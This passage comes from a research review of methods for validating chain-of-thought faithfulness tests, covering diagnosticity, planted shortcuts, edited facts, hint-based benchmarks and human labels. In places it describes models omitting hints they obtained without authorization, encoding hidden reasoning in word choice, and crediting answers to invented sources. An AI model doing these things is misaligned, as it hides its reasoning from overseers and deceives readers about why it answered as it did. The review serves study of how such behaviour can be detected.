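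A lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone. This fails in the opposite case, where the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method assigns no blame to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. The law requires the notice to give the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide responsibility for a joint effect.

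### Does this extend to language models?

Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. Their framework also requires the model to stay fixed while its inputs change, which excludes the unlearning test. The hint test would fit fairly easily, because it compares the model's answers to two versions of a question.

The choice of hints can reverse a result. Anthropic reports that, averaged over all types of hint, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the hint involved information obtained without authorization, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Which model looks more faithful depends on whether the tester cares about hints in general or about the ones a model might have most reason to leave out.

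Rival concepts are a bigger problem for chains of thought than for attributions, because a chain can fail to represent the model's reasoning in very different ways. Max Nadeau, adapting a distinction made by Lanham and colleagues, describes three:

- Post-hoc reasoning: writing the chain does not help the model reach its answer. The chain may still be an accurate record of how the model reached it.
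- Hidden parallel reasoning: the model uses the extra computation that a chain allows, but the text does not contain the results of that computation.
- Encoded reasoning: the model stores information in its choice of words, in a way that a reader would not notice, and uses it in later steps.

We can work out what three of Lanham and colleagues' tests should report about a pure case of each, if the tests make no errors:

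| Chain of thought | Early answering | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hidden parallel | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Encoded | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The tests disagree about every row, and the pattern of verdicts is more informative than a majority vote. A majority vote would pass the hidden parallel chain and the encoded one, although neither text shows the reader how the model reached its answer. The pattern would identify the problem. Real chains will often mix the three cases, and each test can err for other reasons, so a pattern like this can suggest what is wrong but can't establish it.

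Whether the post-hoc chain is faithful depends on what faithfulness means. If it means accuracy, a correct record written afterwards is faithful and should pass the early answering test. If it requires the answer to depend on the chain, the chain should fail. The dispute is over what an explanation has to match, not how to specify a shared standard, which is what Shanklin and colleagues mean by rival concepts.

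The distinction also affects general claims about what makes chains unfaithful. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. This doesn't show that short chains are more faithful in general. A model trained to be brief might learn to pack more hidden meaning into each word, although there is no evidence yet that current models do.

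### Training a model to pass one test

If two tests reward the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, with a framework they call FaithMATE. They used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

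For each question, the researchers sampled 40 chains of thought from a model and scored them all with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they ran the other tests on the trained model.

The tests came from both families that Tutek and colleagues distinguish, contextual and parametric. The contextual tests were early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. CC-SHAP, also contextual, was used only for measurement because it takes about five minutes per question. The parametric test was unlearning, which Sun and colleagues scored by the share of reasoning steps that changed the answer when erased.

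| Trained on | Measured on | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A contextual test | Unlearning, both datasets | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, LogiQA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| One of the four contextual tests | The other three, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| One of the four contextual tests | The other three, LogiQA | 51 of 72 (71%) |

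If training moved the scores at random, about half would improve. The two families therefore seem to have something in common. Improvement carried over between the families more often than among the four contextual tests, which is surprising because those four all work by altering the chain.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that training on unlearning improves contextual scores more consistently than the reverse, but their counts do not support this. When they counted gains from training on unlearning, they left out one combination of model and training method on LogiQA because it did exceptionally badly, improving only one of the five contextual scores, by 0.0001. They included the same combination when they counted gains in the other direction. With it in both counts, training on unlearning improved contextual scores in 80% of cases, and training on a contextual test improved unlearning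 scores in 83%. With it left out of both, the figures are 85% and 82%. The size of the gains did vary more among contextual tests. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens improved the unlearning score 83% as much as training on unlearning itself did, while training on adding mistakes improved it only about 21% as much.

The clearest conflict was between the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing tests. Training on adding mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest this is because the adding-mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer when the chain changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping the same answer. A model that followed the meaning of its chain perfectly would do well on both. But a model can also improve on adding mistakes by becoming more sensitive to edits in general, or on paraphrasing by becoming less sensitive, and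 then it will do worse on the other test.

Most of the changes were small, usually a few hundredths on scales from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. They also depended on the model. For Gemma3-4B on LogiQA, training on a contextual test lowered the unlearning score in five of eight cases, each time by more than chance would easily explain.

Scores on several tests can rise together even if the tests don't measure the same thing. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every case, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, and making better use of the facts in a question might by itself raise a model's scores on several tests. Sun and colleagues examined the chains from one model whose scores rose most and found that gains that appeared on several contextual tests usually came from chains that supported the chosen answer only after training. In one case, the trained model argued that wet brake pads grip better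 because water acts as a bonding agent, and wrongly chose the wet pads. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

Some gains had even less to do with the model's reasoning. In all eight cases where only the adding-mistakes score rose sharply, the original chain was wordy. Training shortened these chains from an average of 899 characters to 730 without changing the correct answers.

The chains that improved most on the unlearning test were mostly different from those that improved most on the contextual tests. Of the 20 chains with the largest unlearning gains, between one and three were also in the top 20 for each contextual test. Average scores can therefore rise together even when the tests respond to different explanations, so the training results are poor evidence that the two families of tests would agree about any particular chain. Sun and colleagues say they do not claim to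 have verified whether any of the tests is valid.

### Agreement among tests of the same claim

Looking for consensus makes sense only among tests of the same claim. If two tests both check whether the model needed the cited features, and one passes an explanation that the other fails, at least one of them is wrong and researchers can look for the fault. If one test checks whether the model needed the features and the other checks whether those features were enough to produce the output, both results may be correct.

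Pooling such tests can also make the result depend on arbitrary details of their design. In the example with a, b and c, we could subtract the sufficiency loss from the comprehensiveness drop. Explanation "a" would then score higher than "b", at −0.3 against −0.5, but only because the two happen to differ by 0.4 on sufficiency and by 0.2 on comprehensiveness. A majority vote has a similar problem. If researchers have invented five tests of one claim and two of another, the vote will nearly always favour the first claim.

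This changes how we should interpret some disagreements between existing tests. Zaman and Srivastava found many chains that failed the hint test but passed the filler-token test. The hint test checks whether the chain mentions a particular influence on the answer, and the filler-token test checks whether the answer depends on the chain's content. A chain can leave out a hint, such as the professor's opinion, and still contain an argument that the model needed. Both verdicts may then be correct, which fits Zaman and Srivastava's description of such chains as incomplete.

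If a researcher can imagine a model for which two tests give correct but conflicting results, the tests are checking different claims. The model with features a, b and c is an example for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. No such example should exist for two versions of the paraphrasing test that differ only in the helper model, because the choice of helper isn't meant to be part of the claim.

Agreement between tests is still useful when they test different claims. A feature that was both necessary and sufficient for the model's output is a better candidate for the model's reason than one that was only necessary. But each result supports a different claim about the feature, and neither confirms that the other test works.

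### Could developers pick a flattering test?

If the right test depends on the use, a developer can choose the use that makes its explanations look best. A company whose method tends to cite features like a could publish excellent results by saying that its customers care about sufficiency, and a competitor whose method tends to cite features like b could do the same by saying that its customers care about comprehensiveness. Azzolin and colleagues similarly warn that banks could keep the settings of a test secret and lead customers to overestimate how faithful the banks' explanations are.

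Shanklin and colleagues argue that the developer has to justify the choice based on the setting, and that some choices cannot be justified. In the credit case, this requirement constrains the bank somewhat because the bank did not write the rules. The commentary, the purposes of the law and the form of the notice are all public, and an auditor could use them to challenge a bank that compared applicants to an unusually favourable profile. The framework also forbids choosing a test's comparisons by looking at the model's scores, which stops a developer from keeping only the inputs on which an explanation does well.

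However, that rule does not stop a developer from trying ten complete specifications and publishing the best. Even the credit case leaves open how to treat joint effects, so two banks could defend different rankings of the same reasons equally well. The reply is weaker still for a general-purpose chatbot. A student might use its chains of thought to check a calculation, a company to look for bias, or a laboratory to watch for dangerous plans, and no regulation specifies which of these uses the developer should test for.

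Requiring a single official test would not remove the problem, because whoever chose it would still have to decide what explanations should be taken to mean, and would be deciding for every use at once. A better safeguard is for developers to state their specification and their reasons for it before seeing any results, and then to report results under every other specification that the setting leaves open. The choice did not matter if an explanation does well under all of them, but if it does well under only one, readers can see how much depends on the developer's argument for that one.

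## Can a known answer be built in order to check the tests?

Researchers can't read a large model's true reasons directly, but they have tried setting up cases in which they know at least one thing about those reasons, to see whether a faithfulness test gives the right verdict. Radiologists check scanners in a similar way, using objects whose contents they already know. Each case built for a model relies on an assumption in place of the missing ground truth, so how much it can show depends on how safe that assumption is.

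### Telling real explanations from random numbers

The simplest assumption is that an explanation made of random numbers is unfaithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used it to compare six tests for attributions. They define the diagnosticity of a test F as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

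D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that the test ranks u above v. A perfect test has a diagnosticity of 1, and a test that ranks explanations at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

To estimate diagnosticity, the researchers needed pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was more faithful. For each pair, they picked a text at random and explained the model's output with a randomly chosen attribution method, such as LIME or leave-one-out. The other explanation gave each word a random number between 0 and 1. They assumed that the first explanation was almost always more faithful, because only it was based on the model. If this is wrong for a share ε of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most ε, since each mislabelled pair can change only one result.

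They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of two text classifiers (BERT and a convolutional network) and three datasets of film reviews and news. The table gives averages over the datasets:

| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adds words back, least important first) | 73% | 75% | 87 |
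| Correlation of importance with the effect of deletion | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the answer changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which scored highest on average and need few runs.

Ties account for most of the gap between the 8% in the bottom row and the score expected from guessing. Deleting one word rarely changes the answer, so the test usually gives both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. If each tie counted as half a success, the test could score up to 54%. That is still too low to be useful, but the 8% doesn't mean the test tends to score random numbers higher.

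The best test ranked a real attribution above random numbers in only 77% of the pairs. In the rest, the test may have been wrong, or the attribution may have been no better than random for that text. We can't tell which, because the researchers argue that ε is small but cannot measure it.

A test could also have high diagnosticity and still be useless for the choice people face, between methods such as LIME and leave-one-out, because diagnosticity compares explanations only with random numbers. On one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first of four methods and LIME last, while another of the six tests ranked them the other way round.

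The set-up may also favour some tests. LIME and leave-one-out supplied about a third of the real attributions, and both work by altering the text, as all six tests do. Ju and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a deletion test may score well for picking out explanations that were themselves made by deletion.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Random numbers give researchers an explanation that is probably wrong. To get closer to knowing the right one, researchers can train the model to rely on a feature they chose. For example, they can add the invented word "zorbit" to some film reviews in the training data and label all of those reviews positive. A model that learns this shortcut will call a new review positive because it contains "zorbit", so a faithful attribution should rank that word first.

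*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol for checking whether attribution methods reveal word-level shortcuts, with two scores to measure how well they do. It compares many configurations of the four most popular methods for text classifiers. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior revealed shortcuts better than more highly regarded ones.

The protocol evaluates attribution methods, but researchers could use the same models to evaluate faithfulness tests. They would give a test two attributions, one that ranks "zorbit" first and one that ranks it last, and see which scores higher. Telling these apart is harder than rejecting random numbers, because the wrong attribution can give high ranks to words such as "superb" that look like good reasons.

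This check assumes that the model relies on the planted word, "zorbit". Researchers can add the word to negative reviews and see whether the answers change. A change would show that the word has an effect, but not that it is the only reason for every answer. If a glowing review also contains "zorbit", either the word or the praise might have been enough to produce the answer, so an attribution that cites the praise may be partly right. Adding a word and watching the answer is also very close to what deletion tests do, so a planted shortcut favors them over tests that work in other ways.

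### Two models that answer "No" for different reasons

A written explanation can cite a fact that isn't in the input, so planting a word there is not enough to check tests of these explanations. Zaman and Srivastava instead change the facts a model works from, a method they call causal diagnosticity.

Suppose the question is whether you can pay in euros at a café beside the Eiffel Tower. Researchers edit one copy of a model to place the tower in London and another to place it in Tokyo. Both copies answer "No". The explanation "The tower is in London, where people pay in pounds" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, and the reverse is true of an explanation that cites Tokyo and yen. Both explanations support the answer equally well, so a test can't identify the faithful one by checking only whether it fits the answer. Diagnosticity is again the share of pairs in which the test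 scores the faithful explanation higher.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The first number in each cell is for Qwen and the second for Gemma:

| Test of a chain of thought | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
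| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

The version that Zaman and Srivastava presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 describes filler tokens as the best test overall. The scores support this only for Qwen, where the test averages 0.58. For Gemma it averages 0.39, which is worse than guessing, and averaged across both models it ranks fourth of the five tests. Paraphrasing is the steadiest test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, and in five of them by more than chance would easily explain. But its average is only 0.55, so it picks the faithful explanation about 11 times out of 20.

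Two tests of explanations written after the answer did far worse. Simulatability never scored above 0.08, and counterfactual edits scored 0 every time. Ties probably caused these low scores too, because both tests give only a pass or a fail. When the researchers scored the filler-token test as pass or fail, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Pass/fail tests are therefore poor for comparing two explanations, but these scores do not show that the tests' pass/fail results are usually wrong.

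### Does an edited model use the planted reason?

The labels are right only if each edited copy reaches its answer through the planted fact. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made each edit by putting the new fact in the prompt, so the model's parameters still contained the old one. A model could ignore the new fact, or answer "No" for some other reason.

To check the edits, they measured how predictable each explanation was under the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. This held for nearly every pair in fact-checking but for fewer than half in analogies. The best score in the table, 0.94 for CC-SHAP, is on analogies, the task with the least trustworthy labels. If 55% of those labels were reversed, a perfect test would score 0.45, and a score of 0.94 would have to reflect something other than faithfulness.

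Even a good result on this check is weak evidence. If the prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in London, the model will assign a high probability to a sentence that repeats this, whether or not it used the fact to answer the question. Asking other questions that depend on the tower's location would be a better check. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their method depends on edits carrying over to new wordings and new chains of reasoning, but they decided that building such questions for their tasks would take too much work.

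They also tried MEMIT, an editing method that changes the model's parameters, and concluded that the choice of method makes little difference, because the tests' scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.91 on fact-checking. But the correlation is high because two of the tests, simulatability and counterfactual edits, scored almost 0 under both methods. Without those two, it is about −0.37. For Qwen, the filler-token score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and the early-answering score from 0.75 to 0.48.

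How researchers plant a fact should not affect whether a test can recognise an explanation that cites it. So either one of the editing methods often fails to plant the fact, or the tests respond to how it was planted. Either way, the high scores for filler tokens and early answering on this task are not good evidence that the tests work.

### Labels from planted hints

Researchers can also put a known reason for the answer in the question, without changing the model. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built BonaFide, a benchmark of chains of thought with labels that they treat as ground truth. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of the benchmark based on misleading hints. Each hint points to a wrong answer, and the benchmark keeps only the chains whose final answer follows the hint. A chain counts as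 faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and as unfaithful if it omits the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source.

The model here is unmodified and writes its own chains of thought. The evidence that the hint influenced the answer is also fairly good, because a model is unlikely to pick the hint's wrong answer to a hard factual question by chance.

The weak point is the rule for turning this knowledge into a label. The biasing-feature test uses the same rule, so these labels cannot independently check that test. The labels are also open to the objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The objection does not apply to chains that credit an invented source, because they falsely state where the answer came from.

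Of the 1,016 chains that Wang and colleagues used, 889 count as unfaithful, so a test that labeled every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a test, researchers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half.

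Suppose a test gives two unfaithful chains suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an unfaithful chain with a faithful one, and the unfaithful chain has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A test that fails every chain has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a test with an AUROC well below 0.5 tends to give faithful chains higher suspicion scores than unfaithful ones.

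Wang and colleagues compared several tests on the BonaFide chains and on FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark with labels from human experts. Two of the tests show how much the choice of labels matters. One is early answering, and the other is Info Gain, which uses the probabilities of the model's outputs. These are the AUROCs with Qwen3-4B:

| Source of the labels | Dataset | Early answering | Info Gain |
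|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | BonaFide | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Human experts | AQuA (algebra) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Human experts | LogiQA (logic) | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Human experts | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Human experts | HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With the hint labels, Info Gain looks like a good test and early answering looks useless, but on logic and common misconceptions, early answering is clearly better. With Llama-3.1-8B, the order reverses on the same datasets. Both the questions and the labels differ. The labels also check different claims, so early answering could correctly pass a chain that BonaFide correctly labels as unfaithful.

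A more basic problem with this comparison is that the labels and the measurements describe different models. The labels describe the ten models that wrote the BonaFide chains, but Wang and colleagues fed all the chains to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured those two models instead. A detector can still do well, because the label depends on whether the text acknowledges the hint, and any model that reads the text has access to that. But it may then be detecting the acknowledgement rather than the process that produced the answer.

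*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, found AUROCs below 0.5 for tests that alter the chain. This is strong evidence that those tests don't detect what BonaFide counts as unfaithful. But the tests were designed to detect answers that don't depend on their chains, and the result leaves open whether they do, at least for the hint-based chains.

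### Scoring the tests against human labels

Angdembay and colleagues scored tests against FaithCoT-Bench's human labels for 1,303 chains of thought from four models. Annotators had marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. Someone who knew only which answers were wrong could therefore detect unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 0.70.

AUROC is vulnerable to this in a way that diagnosticity, as Chan and colleagues or Zaman and Srivastava measure it, is not. Those researchers compare two explanations of the same answer, while AUROC also compares chains from different questions. A test can therefore get a good AUROC by detecting hard questions, on which models make more mistakes. To remove this effect, Angdembay and colleagues also scored right and wrong answers separately:

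| Test | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Whether earlier text supports each step | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Step removal deletes one step of the chain at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer. A larger change should mean a more faithful chain, but when the answer was right, the test ranked chains in the wrong order about two thirds of the time. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem fills in the missing step, so its answer barely changes. A model that is justifying an answer it has already reached may depend more on the exact text.

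For wrong answers, only the judge did detectably better than chance. The other tests therefore gave no evidence about which chains leading to wrong answers were faithful. For right answers, the support test scored 0.63, barely better than the 0.62 from counting the steps.

The step-removal result seems to conflict with the 0.77 that early answering scored on TruthfulQA, because both tests treat a stable answer as a bad sign. The conflict may arise because Wang and colleagues ran early answering on a model that had not written the chains. They may also have counted a stable answer as a good sign.

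### Are the annotators the judge that researchers ruled out?

FaithCoT-Bench's expert annotators agreed closely with one another (kappa between 0.81 and 0.97), but they have no more access to the model's process than the loan officer who reads the refusal letter. Their agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but it doesn't show that they measure faithfulness, because the annotators would have agreed just as closely if they had all marked plausibility instead.

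People can recognise some unfaithful chains of thought from the text. If a chain argues for option B but then answers C, the argument probably did not produce the answer, and the annotators' labels may be good evidence. The labels are much weaker evidence when a fluent chain leads to the answer it gives, because a model that had chosen its answer in advance could have written the same text.

The judge's success is ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini read the question, the options and the chain, much the same material the annotators had. If both were judging how convincing the chain was, they would agree whether or not the chain was faithful.

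Angdembay and colleagues accept that annotators plausibly knew which answers were right, and that this may partly explain why so much of the labelled unfaithfulness is in wrong answers. They give two main reasons for thinking that their results are not just a product of the annotation:

- The results stay the same when they use the benchmark's simple label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" instead of its four-way code. But the two labels agree on 95.7% of chains and come from the same benchmark, so this adds little.
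- Step removal also ranked chains the wrong way round on a second set, which had no human labels.

To make the second set, they asked a model questions and kept the ones it got wrong. They asked these again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was right. If the model switched to B and its chain did not mention the hint, the chain counted as unfaithful. The faithful chains came from questions the model had solved without a hint. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.39 on Llama-3.1-8B's chains and 0.25 on Qwen-2.5-7B's.

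This support is weaker than it seems, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The faithful chains all come from questions the model could solve, so it should be able to recover when a step is deleted from those chains. The other label is also doubtful. When the researchers asked again without the hint, Llama solved 59% of the questions on which it had supposedly needed one, so in many of those cases the hint may not have caused the switch.

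The human labels have also changed considerably. From one release of FaithCoT-Bench to a later one, the number of chains with right answers but unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of labelled chains rose from 1,183 to 1,303. The share of unfaithful chains that had wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. Until July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

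The benchmark therefore relies on the human judgment that Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out. It is useful for showing which tests match the judgments of careful readers. But when the result of step removal differs from the annotators' judgment of a chain, the labels can't show which is right.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary cases?

A planted influence is useful for checking a test only if the test performs similarly on ordinary influences. A planted hint or an edited fact is usually a single, simple influence, whereas an ordinary answer may depend on many at once, so a test could detect the planted influence every time and miss the ordinary ones.

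Angdembay and colleagues tried to measure how similar constructed and ordinary unfaithfulness are. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise constructed unfaithful chains, then tested the probes on the human-labelled ones. If the two kinds of unfaithfulness look alike inside the model, a probe trained on the first should work on the second.

The researchers built the unfaithful chains in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the right answer and told it to write convincing reasoning that led to it. Probes could tell these chains from real solutions in all seven models tested, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81. But when the researchers applied Llama's probes to human-labelled chains with wrong answers, the AUROC averaged 0.43 across the model's layers, which is no better than guessing.

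The second way was to use the hinted questions described above. Llama's probes trained on those questions averaged 0.62 on the same human-labelled chains, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.017). Probes given only the questions did no better than guessing, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain this result. Qwen's probes averaged 0.48. They did better when trained on hinted logic questions instead of mathematics, but Llama's stopped working with that change.

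The neatest construction was the worst substitute for the annotators' labels, and the better one worked only for some combinations of model and subject. The human labels also limit this finding, since a probe may fail to carry over either because the constructed chains are artificial or because the annotators were marking something else.

### What is left of the claim that there is no ground truth?

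These constructions count against the claim that ground truth is impossible in principle. If a hint suggests an obscure wrong answer, and the model picks that answer but credits it to a source that doesn't exist, researchers know from how they set up the case that the explanation is false. They don't need to read the model's parameters or judge whether the explanation is convincing.

But the hint reveals only one influence on one answer, and doesn't show how the model weighed it against everything else. A constructed case can therefore show that a particular statement is false much more easily than it can show that a whole explanation is faithful.

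The constructions also don't solve the problem that an explanation has no definite claim until somebody specifies one. Each answer key includes its own specification. Zaman and Srivastava's key is based on whether the explanation cites the planted fact, and BonaFide's hint labels are based on whether the chain acknowledges the hint. This difference is one reason a test can do well on one key and badly on another without either key being wrong.

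Ground truth is still unavailable for an ordinary answer from an unedited model, because nobody has planted a known answer in that model. In PROMIS, doctors could perform the mapping biopsy on the same kind of men who would later have the scan. Researchers testing explanations have an equivalent of that biopsy only for models in which they have planted the answer themselves.

### Does a combination beat the best single test?

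With known answers, researchers could check whether several tests combined do better than the best single test. Chan and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava, and Angdembay and colleagues score the standard faithfulness tests one at a time, and none reports results for a vote among the tests.

In the closest result, Angdembay and colleagues combined the GPT-4o-mini judge with a probe on 144 of Llama's chains with wrong answers. The combination was modestly but significantly better than the judge alone. The two methods' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), as we would hope for methods that don't share errors. But the result covers only one model and one kind of answer, and the labels came from annotators. The probe was also trained on labels of this kind, unlike a standard faithfulness test.

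There is no general reason to expect a majority vote among tests to be more accurate than the best single test. Suppose three tests with independent errors are right 70%, 70% and 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 87% of the time, less often than the best test alone. If the third test is instead wrong more often than not, and right only 35% of the time, the vote is right 64% of the time, less often than either of the other two tests alone.

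Researchers who knew that the third test was wrong more often than right could reverse its results, and the vote would then be right 76% of the time. They could also sort the explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones and check whether the tests make the same mistakes. Agreement among the tests can't show whether a test should be reversed or whether the tests share mistakes, so even a small, artificial answer key is useful. But the weights it suggests may be wrong in other settings. Step removal was wrong more often than right on right answers and no better than guessing on wrong ones, so reversing its results would help with right answers and add noise on wrong ones.
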